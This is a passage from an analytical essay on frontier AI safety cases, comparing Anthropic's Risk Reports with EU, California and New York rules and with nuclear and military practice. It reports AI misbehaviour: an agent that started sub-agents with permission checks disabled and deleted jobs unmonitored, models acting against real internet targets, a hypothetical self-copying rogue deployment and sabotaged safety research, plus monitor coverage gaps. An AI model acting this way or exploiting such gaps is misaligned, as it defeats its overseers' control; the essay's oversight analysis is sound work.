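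This episode supports both sides. The February Risk Report rated the danger from known biological weapons "very low" while the filters were off, because it had not considered the contractor platforms. Readers who trusted the rating gave Anthropic credit it hadn't earned, and they could not have found the error by reading the report more carefully. In August, Anthropic changed the February rating to "low". Outsiders had no obvious way to find out about the error, so a company using its reports purely to look good would probably have kept quiet.

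A company can gain unearned credit by not publishing a safety case just as easily as by publishing one. Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A reader who compares companies by the number of failures they admit will think best of the ones that admit none.

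### Reasons on the record

Published reasons can also be held against a developer later. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, argues that safety documents matter because they make judgement reviewable, assigning evidence, decisions and the acceptance of remaining risk to particular people. A reader who sees a claim in a system card can ask which internal report and whose approval lie behind it. The correction of the February rating shows some of this at work, because Anthropic had a dated, specific statement to correct. A vague assurance that safety was a priority would have needed no correction. (Whether a court could use such statements is a separate matter.)

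Publishing its reasons holds a developer accountable only if somebody reacts when those reasons turn out to be bad. GovAI argues that if Anthropic had broken a commitment to pause, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. GovAI expects a weaker reaction if Anthropic instead published a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptably high and still justified deployment. Everyone could read the admission, but the company would have broken no promise. An honest report could then make it easier for the company to get away with a dangerous decision.

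Anthropic has never published such a report, so GovAI's prediction is untested. The closest thing is the August report, which attracted some alarming headlines, though Axios also reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. GovAI was less worried than other critics. It already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and the footnote would have let the company argue that it hadn't broken its word. It thought an honest report was better than a promise the company would keep only on paper, especially since the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

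That is a fair defence of dropping the promise, but journalists can easily report a broken promise, while a change from "very low" to "low" in the reports that replaced it requires explanation. Nobody outside the company knows which rating would make it stop. thezvi asked for commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that" in place of assurances that Anthropic would act when required. If the company said in advance what it would do at "medium" and at "high", outsiders could check whether it did so when a rating got worse.

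The argument about unearned credit therefore holds only in a narrower form. People who don't read safety cases probably trust them too much, and developers control enough of the text that a favourable case is weak evidence. But no one has shown that safety cases never affect decisions. Saying that publication does nothing for safety also goes too far, because preparing to show transcripts to an outside reviewer has already exposed a break-in that Anthropic had missed.

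## Do legal duties turn safety cases into compliance documents?

Legal duties probably make developers' safety documents more accurate but less frank. However, the clearest known distortion came from Anthropic's voluntary policy, not a law. European and American rules require developers to publish documents or send them to a regulator, but developers can release a model without a regulator accepting them.

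### The European Model Report

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to meet these duties or show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models.

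Under that chapter a developer writes a Model Report, the closest thing in these rules to a safety case. The developer must include:

- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, with its safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to develop, release or use the model, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
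- the results of all tests relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- any available reports by external evaluators, or the company's reasons for not involving any

The description of the decision is the most unusual item, because the safety cases published so far mostly leave it out. A company can still write a flattering account after the decision, but misleading a regulator is riskier than leaving the subject out of a voluntary report.

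A developer that follows the Code may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, assess the model again and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or recall it. But the developer also writes the criteria for that judgment, although the Code requires it to divide most risks into measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and to leave a margin for error.

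The developer must write the report before putting the model on the market and give the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, an unredacted copy by the time of release. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the report may arrive up to 15 business days late, but the developer must send an interim version without delay, containing its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risks. The interim version can leave out the test results, so the Office may wait about three weeks to see the evidence behind those reasons.

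The public may get much less than the Office. Companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. For their most capable models, they must send the Office a new version of the full report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace the current one.

All these deadlines depend on a sale. The rule against going ahead with unacceptable risks also covers development and internal use, but a model that never reaches the market, such as Anthropic's Model 2, does not require its own Model Report.

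The AI Office doesn't approve the report. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model, or order a recall. A recall is a serious power, but the Commission would use it on a product that customers already rely on.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's general approach to reviewing its risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model" or to use one extensively inside the company. The company doesn't have to show that it carried out this review for any particular model.

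By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. SB 53 therefore requires the information that goes into a safety case but not the argument that connects it.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential. According to a California Assembly analysis, earlier drafts would have made the assessments public, and legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

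SB 53 is clearer than Anthropic's policy about private access, the subject of the dispute over Mythos Preview. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party for use, unless that party is mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. Private access can therefore trigger the duty to publish.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks, file disclosures and report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

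New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. In November the new office opened registration and the attorney general set up an AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

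These fines are small for the companies concerned. OpenAI's revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter is about $1 million every 20 minutes. A company is more likely to obey to avoid a public finding that it misled the state than to avoid the fine.

### What a licence would change

| Regime | What the developer supplies | Deadline | Who sees it | Can a regulator block release in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
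| EU Code, enforceable through the AI Act since August 2026 | A Model Report with reasons and evidence | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The AI Office in full; the public may get a summary | No, but the Commission can order a recall |
| California's SB 53, in force | A framework and summaries of risk assessments | By release; every three months for internal use | The public, except for the internal-use summaries | No |
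| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A framework, disclosures and incident reports | Registration by 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | No |
| Nuclear licensing | A full safety case | Before the regulator grants a licence | The regulator | Yes |

In nuclear power, a weak safety case costs the operator money because the plant can't start until the regulator is satisfied. The regulator can also ask questions while the design can still change. AI developers do not have to wait for outside approval before releasing a model. If the AI Office finds a flaw in a Model Report, millions of customers may already be using the model.

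Requiring a licence doesn't ensure that operators write candid safety cases, however. British rail operators needed approval for theirs, but Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash heard that the main motive for writing them was compliance. An operator seeking approval has a strong reason to play down anything that might delay it. Licensing works better than a filing requirement only if the regulator has the staff and knowledge to find what the applicant has played down.

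It is doubtful whether any government yet has the necessary expertise in frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's SB 53 on the grounds that companies hold much of that expertise. The law lets them design their own precautions while the government checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws. (Some of the report's contributors and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the filings.) *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

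The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone isn't enough. The disagreement is partly about timing, since Singer and colleagues don't think regulation should end with SB 53 either. The break-ins of summer 2026 strengthened the case for going beyond SB 53, because some safeguards failed even though companies had described them publicly.

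On 18 November, the governor's office recommended in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that California set minimum standards, require independent testing from training through to deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. These recommendations are not law. They would bring the state much closer to licensing, although the announcement doesn't include a requirement that companies get the state's consent before a release. For now, no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

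### Thresholds that cost money to cross

Many safety frameworks require a company to take expensive measures once a model crosses a threshold. The evidence on whether a model has crossed it is usually ambiguous, and the people who interpret that evidence work for the company that would pay for the measures. They can lean towards concluding that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, even if no one lies.

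GovAI reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because, the company argued, the old one gave it an incentive not to declare higher thresholds crossed. Crossing them would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, has described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable judgements. He had an interest in showing that the old policy needed replacing, but companies rarely volunteer that their risk assessments were under this kind of pressure.

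Karnofsky also thinks some of the old requirements distorted the safety work. To meet one security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures that protect model weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that it neglected more ordinary security as a result. The requirements for later levels seemed so far out of reach that they gave staff little to work toward. He also warns that people tend to follow only the letter of a rule they find unreasonable.

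But Karnofsky credits the same policy with a success. Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons, which took the cooperation of many teams that had other priorities. In 2025 it wrote a report on those safeguards for its board and the public. Karnofsky says that when colleagues now propose loosening a safeguard, someone often points out that they will have to explain the change in the next update. This is one insider's recollection, but it is among the best evidence that a published document can influence later decisions. His account also suggests that a requirement helps when the company can meet it with effort, but distorts the work when it can't.

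Legislation didn't cause the problem at Anthropic. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53, and the company had set the old thresholds itself. But SB 53 could make the problem worse, because California can now fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, or to define their thresholds so loosely that nobody can prove they have crossed one.

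A company can also change its commitments. SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can use this to fix a badly drawn threshold, or to loosen one that a model is about to cross. The EU Code partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. A company that forecast this for the spring and still reports in the autumn that it hasn't happened will face questions about why.

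GovAI notes that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, separate from its voluntary promises. This separation is useful because a company that could be fined for missing any of its goals would set easier ones. But outsiders have to work out which promises are legally binding, and those may not be the ones they care about most.

The voluntary documents are still subject to the law despite the separation. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is general, so it applies to what Anthropic writes in a Risk Report, whichever framework the report belongs to.

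### Safety claims in court

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, accusing it of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The states are Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The suits rely on consumer protection laws, which long predate frontier AI (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026).

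Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, objected that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves and others. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built age-specific protections many competitors lack. Both statements appear in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The courts have not ruled on the allegations.

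Most of the alleged harms are far from the catastrophes that safety cases cover, though Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also complain about hacking. The suits are relevant because the states compare a company's public safety claims with what its product did. A prosecutor could use a system card or a risk report in the same way.

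Consumer-law suits could also cost a company much more than any fine under SB 53. Eight states' suits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That settlement is 18,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A lawyer checking a draft risk report would probably worry more about consumer law than about the AI statute.

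Anthropic has faced another legal risk since its shares began trading in November. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything that matters to the share price, and shareholders who lose money can sue. By contrast, only the attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its training delay, so investors seem to pay attention to its safety decisions. If a model caused a disaster and the shares fell, shareholders would likely cite a rating of "very low" risk as evidence that the company had misled them.

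Legal duties should make false claims less common, because a company that expects to defend a sentence in court will want to know what evidence supports it, who approved it and whether anyone disagreed. Safety engineers have been asking for roughly this discipline.

But liability also makes candour riskier. A plaintiff could use Anthropic's admissions about its training errors and disabled biological weapons filters against it, and a much blander summary would probably still have met the company's duties under SB 53. Vague text is often the safest legally, because courts tend to dismiss general assurances as sales talk, while a specific claim can be proved wrong. Liability could therefore lead companies to make fewer claims of any kind, leaving outsiders with less to check.

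Legislators can reduce this effect by protecting honest mistakes. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The exemption would probably cover the February rating for known biological weapons that Anthropic later corrected, if it was reasonable for the company not to have checked the contractor platforms. Without the exemption, correcting the rating would have looked like an admission of wrongdoing, and the company would have had a reason not to search for the gap.

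The California exemption also protects sincere overconfidence, but only when the belief was reasonable. The officers who signed off the Nimrod safety case believed it, so a test of good faith alone would have excused them. A court that also considered whether their belief was reasonable might not have, given reports that left many hazards open. The exemption is defensible because it includes this second condition.

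Europe's Code similarly states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Neither protection automatically helps a company in a consumer or shareholder lawsuit, where the large sums are at stake.

A new California law, SB 813, gives companies another reason to acquire documents for use in court. A developer can volunteer for an audit by a state-approved body, and if someone later sues over harm from its AI, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability, Moses writes. Some companies will surely buy audits mainly for this purpose. That is tolerable if the auditors are strict, because a company that wants a good defence will have to fix what they find.

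### One document or two

The usual legal advice would be to write two documents, a frank one for the executives and a careful one for everyone else. Executives are more likely to get the worst objections in plain language if the writers don't expect their words to be published. California's legislators accepted the same trade-off between candor and public disclosure when they made the internal-use assessments confidential.

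Outsiders can't tell whether the public and private versions agree. The private August Risk Report expressed less certainty than the public one about the speed of Anthropic's research, and the public learned this only because METR had seen both.

Keeping a separate internal version may also produce less candour than intended, because internal papers can come out in a lawsuit. Opponents of the Makah whale hunt, for example, built much of their case on government emails. A company that expects to be sued may leave its doubts out of both versions and discuss them in a meeting instead, so that executives don't have to answer them in writing and later reviewers have no record of them.

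A single document avoids these discrepancies because the board and the public would read the same argument, and any employee could object to a misleading passage. But its writers would soften the argument before the board saw it, which is worse than a discrepancy if the document is supposed to guide a decision.

It therefore seems better to keep two versions and give both to someone outside the company. The EU Code comes closest to this, because the AI Office receives the unredacted Model Report and can compare it with any public summary. But the company writes the report knowing that a regulator will read it, and the Code doesn't require the company to attach the internal criticism its executives saw.

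California's safeguards are weaker. The state gets only summaries of the internal assessments. When a company redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years, and New York will require the same (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026)). SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. This could expose a contradiction between the public and private versions, but only if an employee notices it and is willing to report it.

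Labelling redactions doesn't solve the problem either, because readers who know a passage is missing still can't tell whether it would make the risk look larger or smaller. Companies could easily fix this by marking each public conclusion that is less certain or less favourable in the internal version. In August, such a note beside Anthropic's public claim about the speed of its research would have given readers most of the information they needed without revealing any research secrets.

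## How long should a safety case be, and how often should it change?

A safety case should be short enough for a decision-maker to read and challenge in one sitting, and its evidence should be filed where a reviewer can find it. Its owners should revise it whenever something it depends on changes. Charles Haddon-Cave came to roughly this view after the Nimrod inquiry, and Britain's nuclear regulator now asks for something similar. AI developers have mostly published long documents months apart, which was too slow for several events in 2026.

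### One short case for an aircraft's whole life

The first of Haddon-Cave's twelve complaints about military safety cases was their length. He recommended that the armed services and their regulator keep one concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft throughout its life, backed by a single register of risks. He wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to have a major role in writing it.

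Haddon-Cave gave six principles for safety cases, with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. Most of them are meant to help readers find, get through and understand the document. "Home-grown" means the organisation writes the case itself, and "proportionate" means it puts most of its effort into the worst hazards, which helps keep the case short. He also wanted the reasoning on display, like the pipes on the outside of the Pompidou Centre in Paris.

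The Ministry of Defence defined a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe. Haddon-Cave proposed a new definition: "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP." ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the British standard for how far an organisation must reduce a risk. Engineers who argue that an aircraft is safe can stop once they have enough supporting evidence, but to argue that its risks are ALARP, they have to ask what else the organisation could do and explain why it hasn't done it. Under that definition, the Nimrod team would have had to write down a reason for not installing fire suppression next to the hot ducts.

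The government rejected the new name. The Military Aviation Authority (2014), which the Ministry of Defence set up in 2010 because of the *Nimrod Review*, lists the name change among the four recommendations that ministers rejected, but gives no reason. The ministry also kept its old definition, although its guidance makes ALARP part of the purpose of a safety case.

The authority did adopt much of the substance. A senior officer responsible for operating the aircraft personally signs a Safety Statement, which declares, on the basis of the safety case, that the risks to life are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Flying stops if the officer withdraws the statement, so it is about as close to a decision tool as a document can be.

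A named owner and better principles did not solve every problem with safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority admits in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that, all too often, well-meaning teams had stored evidence in their safety cases without connecting it to the main claim. It commissioned research into the problem, and the researchers reported in 2016, seven years after the *Nimrod Review*.

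### What ALARP asks for

The authority divides risk into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for the people exposed is intolerable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable, but the officer must also be able to declare it ALARP.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors who assess nuclear safety cases, gives the most detailed instructions on showing this. The operator should document every option it considered for reducing a risk and the criteria it used to choose. The operator may reject an option only if that option is less effective than the chosen one, or if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

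This is hard to apply to AI. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and would halve the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. The company values a life at $10 million and will spend up to ten times the expected benefit, to err on the side of safety.

- If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 a year, the safeguard saves 0.005 lives a year on average. That is worth $50,000, so the company would pay at most $500,000 and would reject the safeguard.
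- If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard saves half a life a year on average. That is worth $5 million, so the company would pay up to $50 million and should install it at once.

Whether the safeguard is worth buying depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. AI developers have mostly expert judgement to go on, whereas nuclear engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves. The calculation still helps because it gives a threshold. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 10,000 a year. Reviewers can argue about whether the chance is above that figure, which is much easier than arguing about whether a risk is "very low".

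The opening overview of Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos Preview lists the safeguards in use and the improvements the company hopes to make. A case that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would also list the measures the company rejected and why. Executives would probably find the list of rejected measures more useful than the risk rating, because they can reverse those decisions.

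Nuclear operators sometimes bring national policy or wider priorities into their argument that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), under names such as "programme ALARP". The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants them to state such considerations separately. It can consider them in its own decision, but they don't belong in the operator's ALARP argument. The same separation would suit the argument that a competitor will build a dangerous model anyway, which may be a good reason to go ahead but doesn't make the model any safer. Anthropic handled this properly in the Mythos update, writing that its "very low" rating would hold even if every developer had models and practices like its own.

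Britain may loosen its safety standard for nuclear power. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the prime minister, lists risk aversion as one of three main regulatory causes of the industry's high costs and delays. Fingleton's taskforce recommended a new test, according to Burges Salmon, a law firm that had proposed an almost identical one. Operators would consider, among other things, what is proportionate to the level of risk, instead of whether a measure is grossly disproportionate. This may be sensible for an industry that can measure how often its equipment fails, but an AI developer whose risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred has more reason to keep the old bias towards safety.

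### How much effort a case deserves

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* assesses whether Google DeepMind's effort matched the danger. It uses three factors from car engineering: how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and whether anyone could bring the situation under control.

Under ISO 26262, the automotive standard behind this method, engineers score each factor and combine the scores into a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. A fault that locks the steering at motorway speed scores the maximum on all three factors and gets a D. Each step down on any factor lowers the level by one, so the same fault would get an A if it could occur only in extremely rare driving situations. Ordinary quality control is enough for faults that fall below A.

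The reviewers rated the criticality of DeepMind's case as high. The case was about severe harm, so severity was high by definition. Exposure could be high if all of Google used the model. Controllability was uncertain, because DeepMind recognised that a model might get around oversight. DeepMind published no such rating, so readers couldn't tell how much rigour it thought the case needed.

The method needs some adjustment for AI. The severity score will hardly vary between uses of the same powerful model, because the worst it could do is much the same. Exposure and controllability vary a great deal, and the developer decides both. It can give the model to fifteen engineers or the whole company, and it can require a person to approve each action or let the model run unsupervised for a weekend. A car's exposure rating stays fairly stable after the design is finished, but an administrator can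 change a model's exposure in a minute by granting it a new permission. The safety case therefore has to state which permissions its rating is based on.

Unlike a car, an AI model might also hide what it is doing from staff, so their good record of catching its honest mistakes is weaker evidence of controllability than it looks.

### 186 pages

Anthropic's 186-page August Risk Report would take more than nine hours to read at three minutes a page. The report covers several models and several dangers, so it isn't quite fair to compare it with a Risk Case, which Haddon-Cave wanted to be a short document for one type of aircraft. But even the Mythos update, which covers one model and one danger, is 60 pages long.

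*Safety Case Development*, a paper on safety engineering practice, warns that the volume of low-level analysis in a large system can make the main argument hard to see. That is a good reason to shorten the August report, but cutting it to twenty pages would lose its most useful details, which are deep inside it.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading with an eye to computer security, calls the risk ratings the least interesting part and the accounts of incidents the useful part. In one incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned what had happened from the missing jobs, because no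 monitor was watching. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record with which to check.

A company writing a twenty-page version might replace this story with a sentence such as "monitoring covers most internal use". The sentence could be true, but a reader would learn nothing about the sensitive cluster. The serious objection to short safety cases is that writers under pressure to be brief have to choose what to omit, and the awkward parts take the most space to explain.

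Lord Cullen wrote in his report on the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that a safety case need only point to the methods the operator had used and to where a reader could find the details. The case could therefore be short, but the operator would still have to do and record all the analysis.

Nuclear operators usually arrange their documents in tiers like this. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the top document to make sense on its own. It should describe the plant, the main hazards, how they are controlled and the conclusions, with clear references to the rest. Below it are reports on parts of the plant, and below those are the calculations and test results. Inspectors also expect the operator to identify weaknesses clearly, for example in the summary, which makes it much harder to hide problems by keeping the document short. Under that rule, the August report would mention the deleted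 jobs in one sentence on the first page, with a reference to the full account.

Anthropic's Mythos update has some of these features. It opens with four findings, one of which admits errors by Anthropic, followed by a one-page table of the threat, the safeguards and the overall rating. Later, Anthropic considers six ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe and labels each reason for reassurance a "weak" or "moderate" mitigating factor. A busy executive could read the opening pages, then turn to any pathway with mostly weak factors. One such pathway is "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model secretly keeps a copy of itself running on company computers. Anthropic rated three of its four mitigating factors weak.

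Cullen's answer depends on readers being able to open the documents a safety case refers to. Regulators and staff usually can, but members of the public often can't. According to rud.is, Anthropic lists ten measures that protect its model weights but has redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Because a reference may lead the public only to redacted text, the public top-level document needs to be more explicit about weaknesses than one written for a board that can open every file.

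Layers can also become inconsistent with each other. *Safety Case Development* says that keeping links between documents consistent is hard and takes rigorous human checking if engineers lack good software for it. Anthropic had this problem within a single document in June, when it corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 system card to match the detailed section. For more than two weeks, anyone who had read only the summary had the wrong risk rating. The error made the model look riskier than Anthropic thought it was, but an error in a summary could also make a model look safer.

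### Keeping a case alive

Lord Cullen led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform, where an explosion and fires killed 167 people in 1988. He wrote that safety cases "should not be seen as a one-off exercise" and saw them as part of a continuing dialogue between the operator and the regulator.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority uses "safety case" for the whole argument and its evidence, which engineers develop throughout the aircraft's life, and "safety case report" for a concise account of the case at one point in time. Engineers can keep working on the case while a reviewer comments on the fixed report and an officer uses it to make a decision. AI developers would find this useful because outside reviews by groups such as METR take weeks, and a text that changed every day would be out of date before the review was finished.

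The assumptions engineers make when they design a system may turn out to be wrong once it is in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, 2015) proposes a continuous cycle to deal with this, with an example from aviation. Engineers identify the uncertain parts of the argument, monitor data that bear on them, analyse how the data affect confidence in the case, and respond by changing the system or the argument.

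In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues applied this to AI using two tools from self-driving cars. Checkable safety arguments are written so that software can test whether the parts still fit together. Safety performance indicators are measurements tied to particular claims. If an indicator shows that a claim no longer holds, the developer can see which other claims depended on it. They demonstrated the approach on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. They wanted only partial automation, and stressed that a sound original argument matters most when the potential harm is severe.

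If a safety case claims that a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with making a pathogen, the developer could send the filter 1,000 disguised requests every week and use the number that get through as the indicator. The trigger could be more than ten getting through, at which point the owner of the case would have to reopen it and restrict access to the model until the team had fixed the filter. The claim could also lapse after 90 days, even if every weekly test had gone well, because attackers keep inventing new disguises and the 1,000 requests will get out of date. The expiry condition in Buhl and colleagues' sketch serves a similar purpose.

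Some important claims, such as that a model has no hidden goals, have no good indicator, but developers can often track the conditions that make a claim plausible. In the Mythos update, Anthropic argues that a model deliberately doing poor safety research would be unlikely to mislead the company about a whole project, or to more than quadruple the time needed to implement an experiment correctly. This argument relies partly on staff checking the model's work. Anthropic expects it to weaken as models become more reliable, presumably because people check reliable tools less. The company could measure the share of experiments that a person still examines line by line, and revisit the argument when that share falls below some level.

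The triggers in the published cases are vague by comparison. The Mythos update has a section called "Observations that could change our risk assessment", but it lists no particular observations. Anthropic writes in that section that small differences in training can change a model's alignment, and that it is "likely" to redo the analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change the rating. Google DeepMind instead tests at regular intervals. According to the DeepMind reviewers, the company assumes that if a model stays below an early warning threshold, models developed before the next test will stay below the dangerous level too. This assumption is hard to rely on when the company is deliberately improving some of the same abilities.

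### How the 2026 documents held up

Anthropic published its August report 30 days after the evidence cut-off of 15 July, compared with 69 days for its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4. But thezvi thought that a month, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, now seemed "quite a while". It was long enough for the report to miss Claude Opus 5, which, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out, Anthropic released after the cut-off.

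The delay mattered less for incidents. Between 25 and 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. These events came after the cut-off, but according to rud.is, they were the main reason Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low". Anthropic evidently didn't use the cut-off as an excuse to ignore bad news. It later used the new rating in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing the August report as the reason.

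Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 between its February and August Risk Reports. METR's outside review of the February report came out a month after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, and didn't cover that model. A report every three to six months is a useful backstop because it makes someone look at the whole company even when nothing seems wrong, but it can't be the main way of keeping a case current when new models arrive every month or two.

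Anthropic can correct its text quickly. It revised the Mythos update on 10 April, three days after publishing it, and corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the same model after one day. Some changes were trivial, such as adding page numbers, but others were substantive. The company removed a quotation from the system card that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Opus 4.6. In the update, it clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its training monitors, not the full system.

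An executive who relied on the text published on 7 April might have thought the monitoring had passed a more thorough test than it had. The rating stayed the same after the correction, which may have been right, but the changelog doesn't record whether the correction led anyone to reconsider the rating or the limited release. For each correction, a living case should record which claims it affects and whether the person who approved the release still agrees with that decision.

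The biological weapons filters, which were off for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, were a much harder test. Any reasonable set of triggers would have included "the filters are off", but the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so there was no measurement to set off that trigger.

A cruder indicator, such as an alert when this platform produced no flags for two months, would probably have caught the problem, perhaps by the summer of 2025. The 62 high-risk transcripts that Anthropic later found, excluding those from its own teams and deliberate tests, average between five and six a month. If flags arrived at random at that rate, the chance of a month with none would be about 0.4%, and the chance of two such months in a row about 1 in 80,000. This calculation is rough, because flags come in clusters and the live filters may be stricter or laxer than the later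 search. Engineers who design indicators should treat an unexpected lack of flags as a warning.

Publishing more often would have helped less. The February report didn't consider the contractor platforms, and monthly reports would have repeated the mistake. The gap closed in April, but the public danger rating didn't change until mid-August. That delay was a failure of the schedule, because the discovery of the gap contradicted a published rating and gave Anthropic a reason to correct it at once.

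Sampling weakens indicators too. According to rud.is, Anthropic's automated monitors check 25% of the riskier actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. If a model misbehaves in 100 separate requests in that other traffic, there is about an 18% chance that the monitor checks any of them. A monitor with that coverage would usually raise no alarms whether or not something was wrong.

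### A worked example

Suppose an AI company faces two decisions in the same week. One team wants to release an update that makes the company's public chat model better with spreadsheets. Another wants to give staff their first access to a new model that can work on the company's code for two days without supervision. Until now, a person has approved every step the company's coding models take.

Both models could do severe harm in principle. The chat model's safety case already covers its uses and safeguards, so the update needs only a short supplement showing that the case still holds. No existing case covers a model that works alone. The table gives one reasonable plan for each, with invented numbers.

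| | Spreadsheet update to the chat model | First internal use of the autonomous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Dangerous abilities are within 5% of the model in the original case. The filters work as well as before. The model has no new tools or users. | The model can't reach the internet or change its own permissions. Monitors see everything it does. Staff can stop it within five minutes and undo its changes. |
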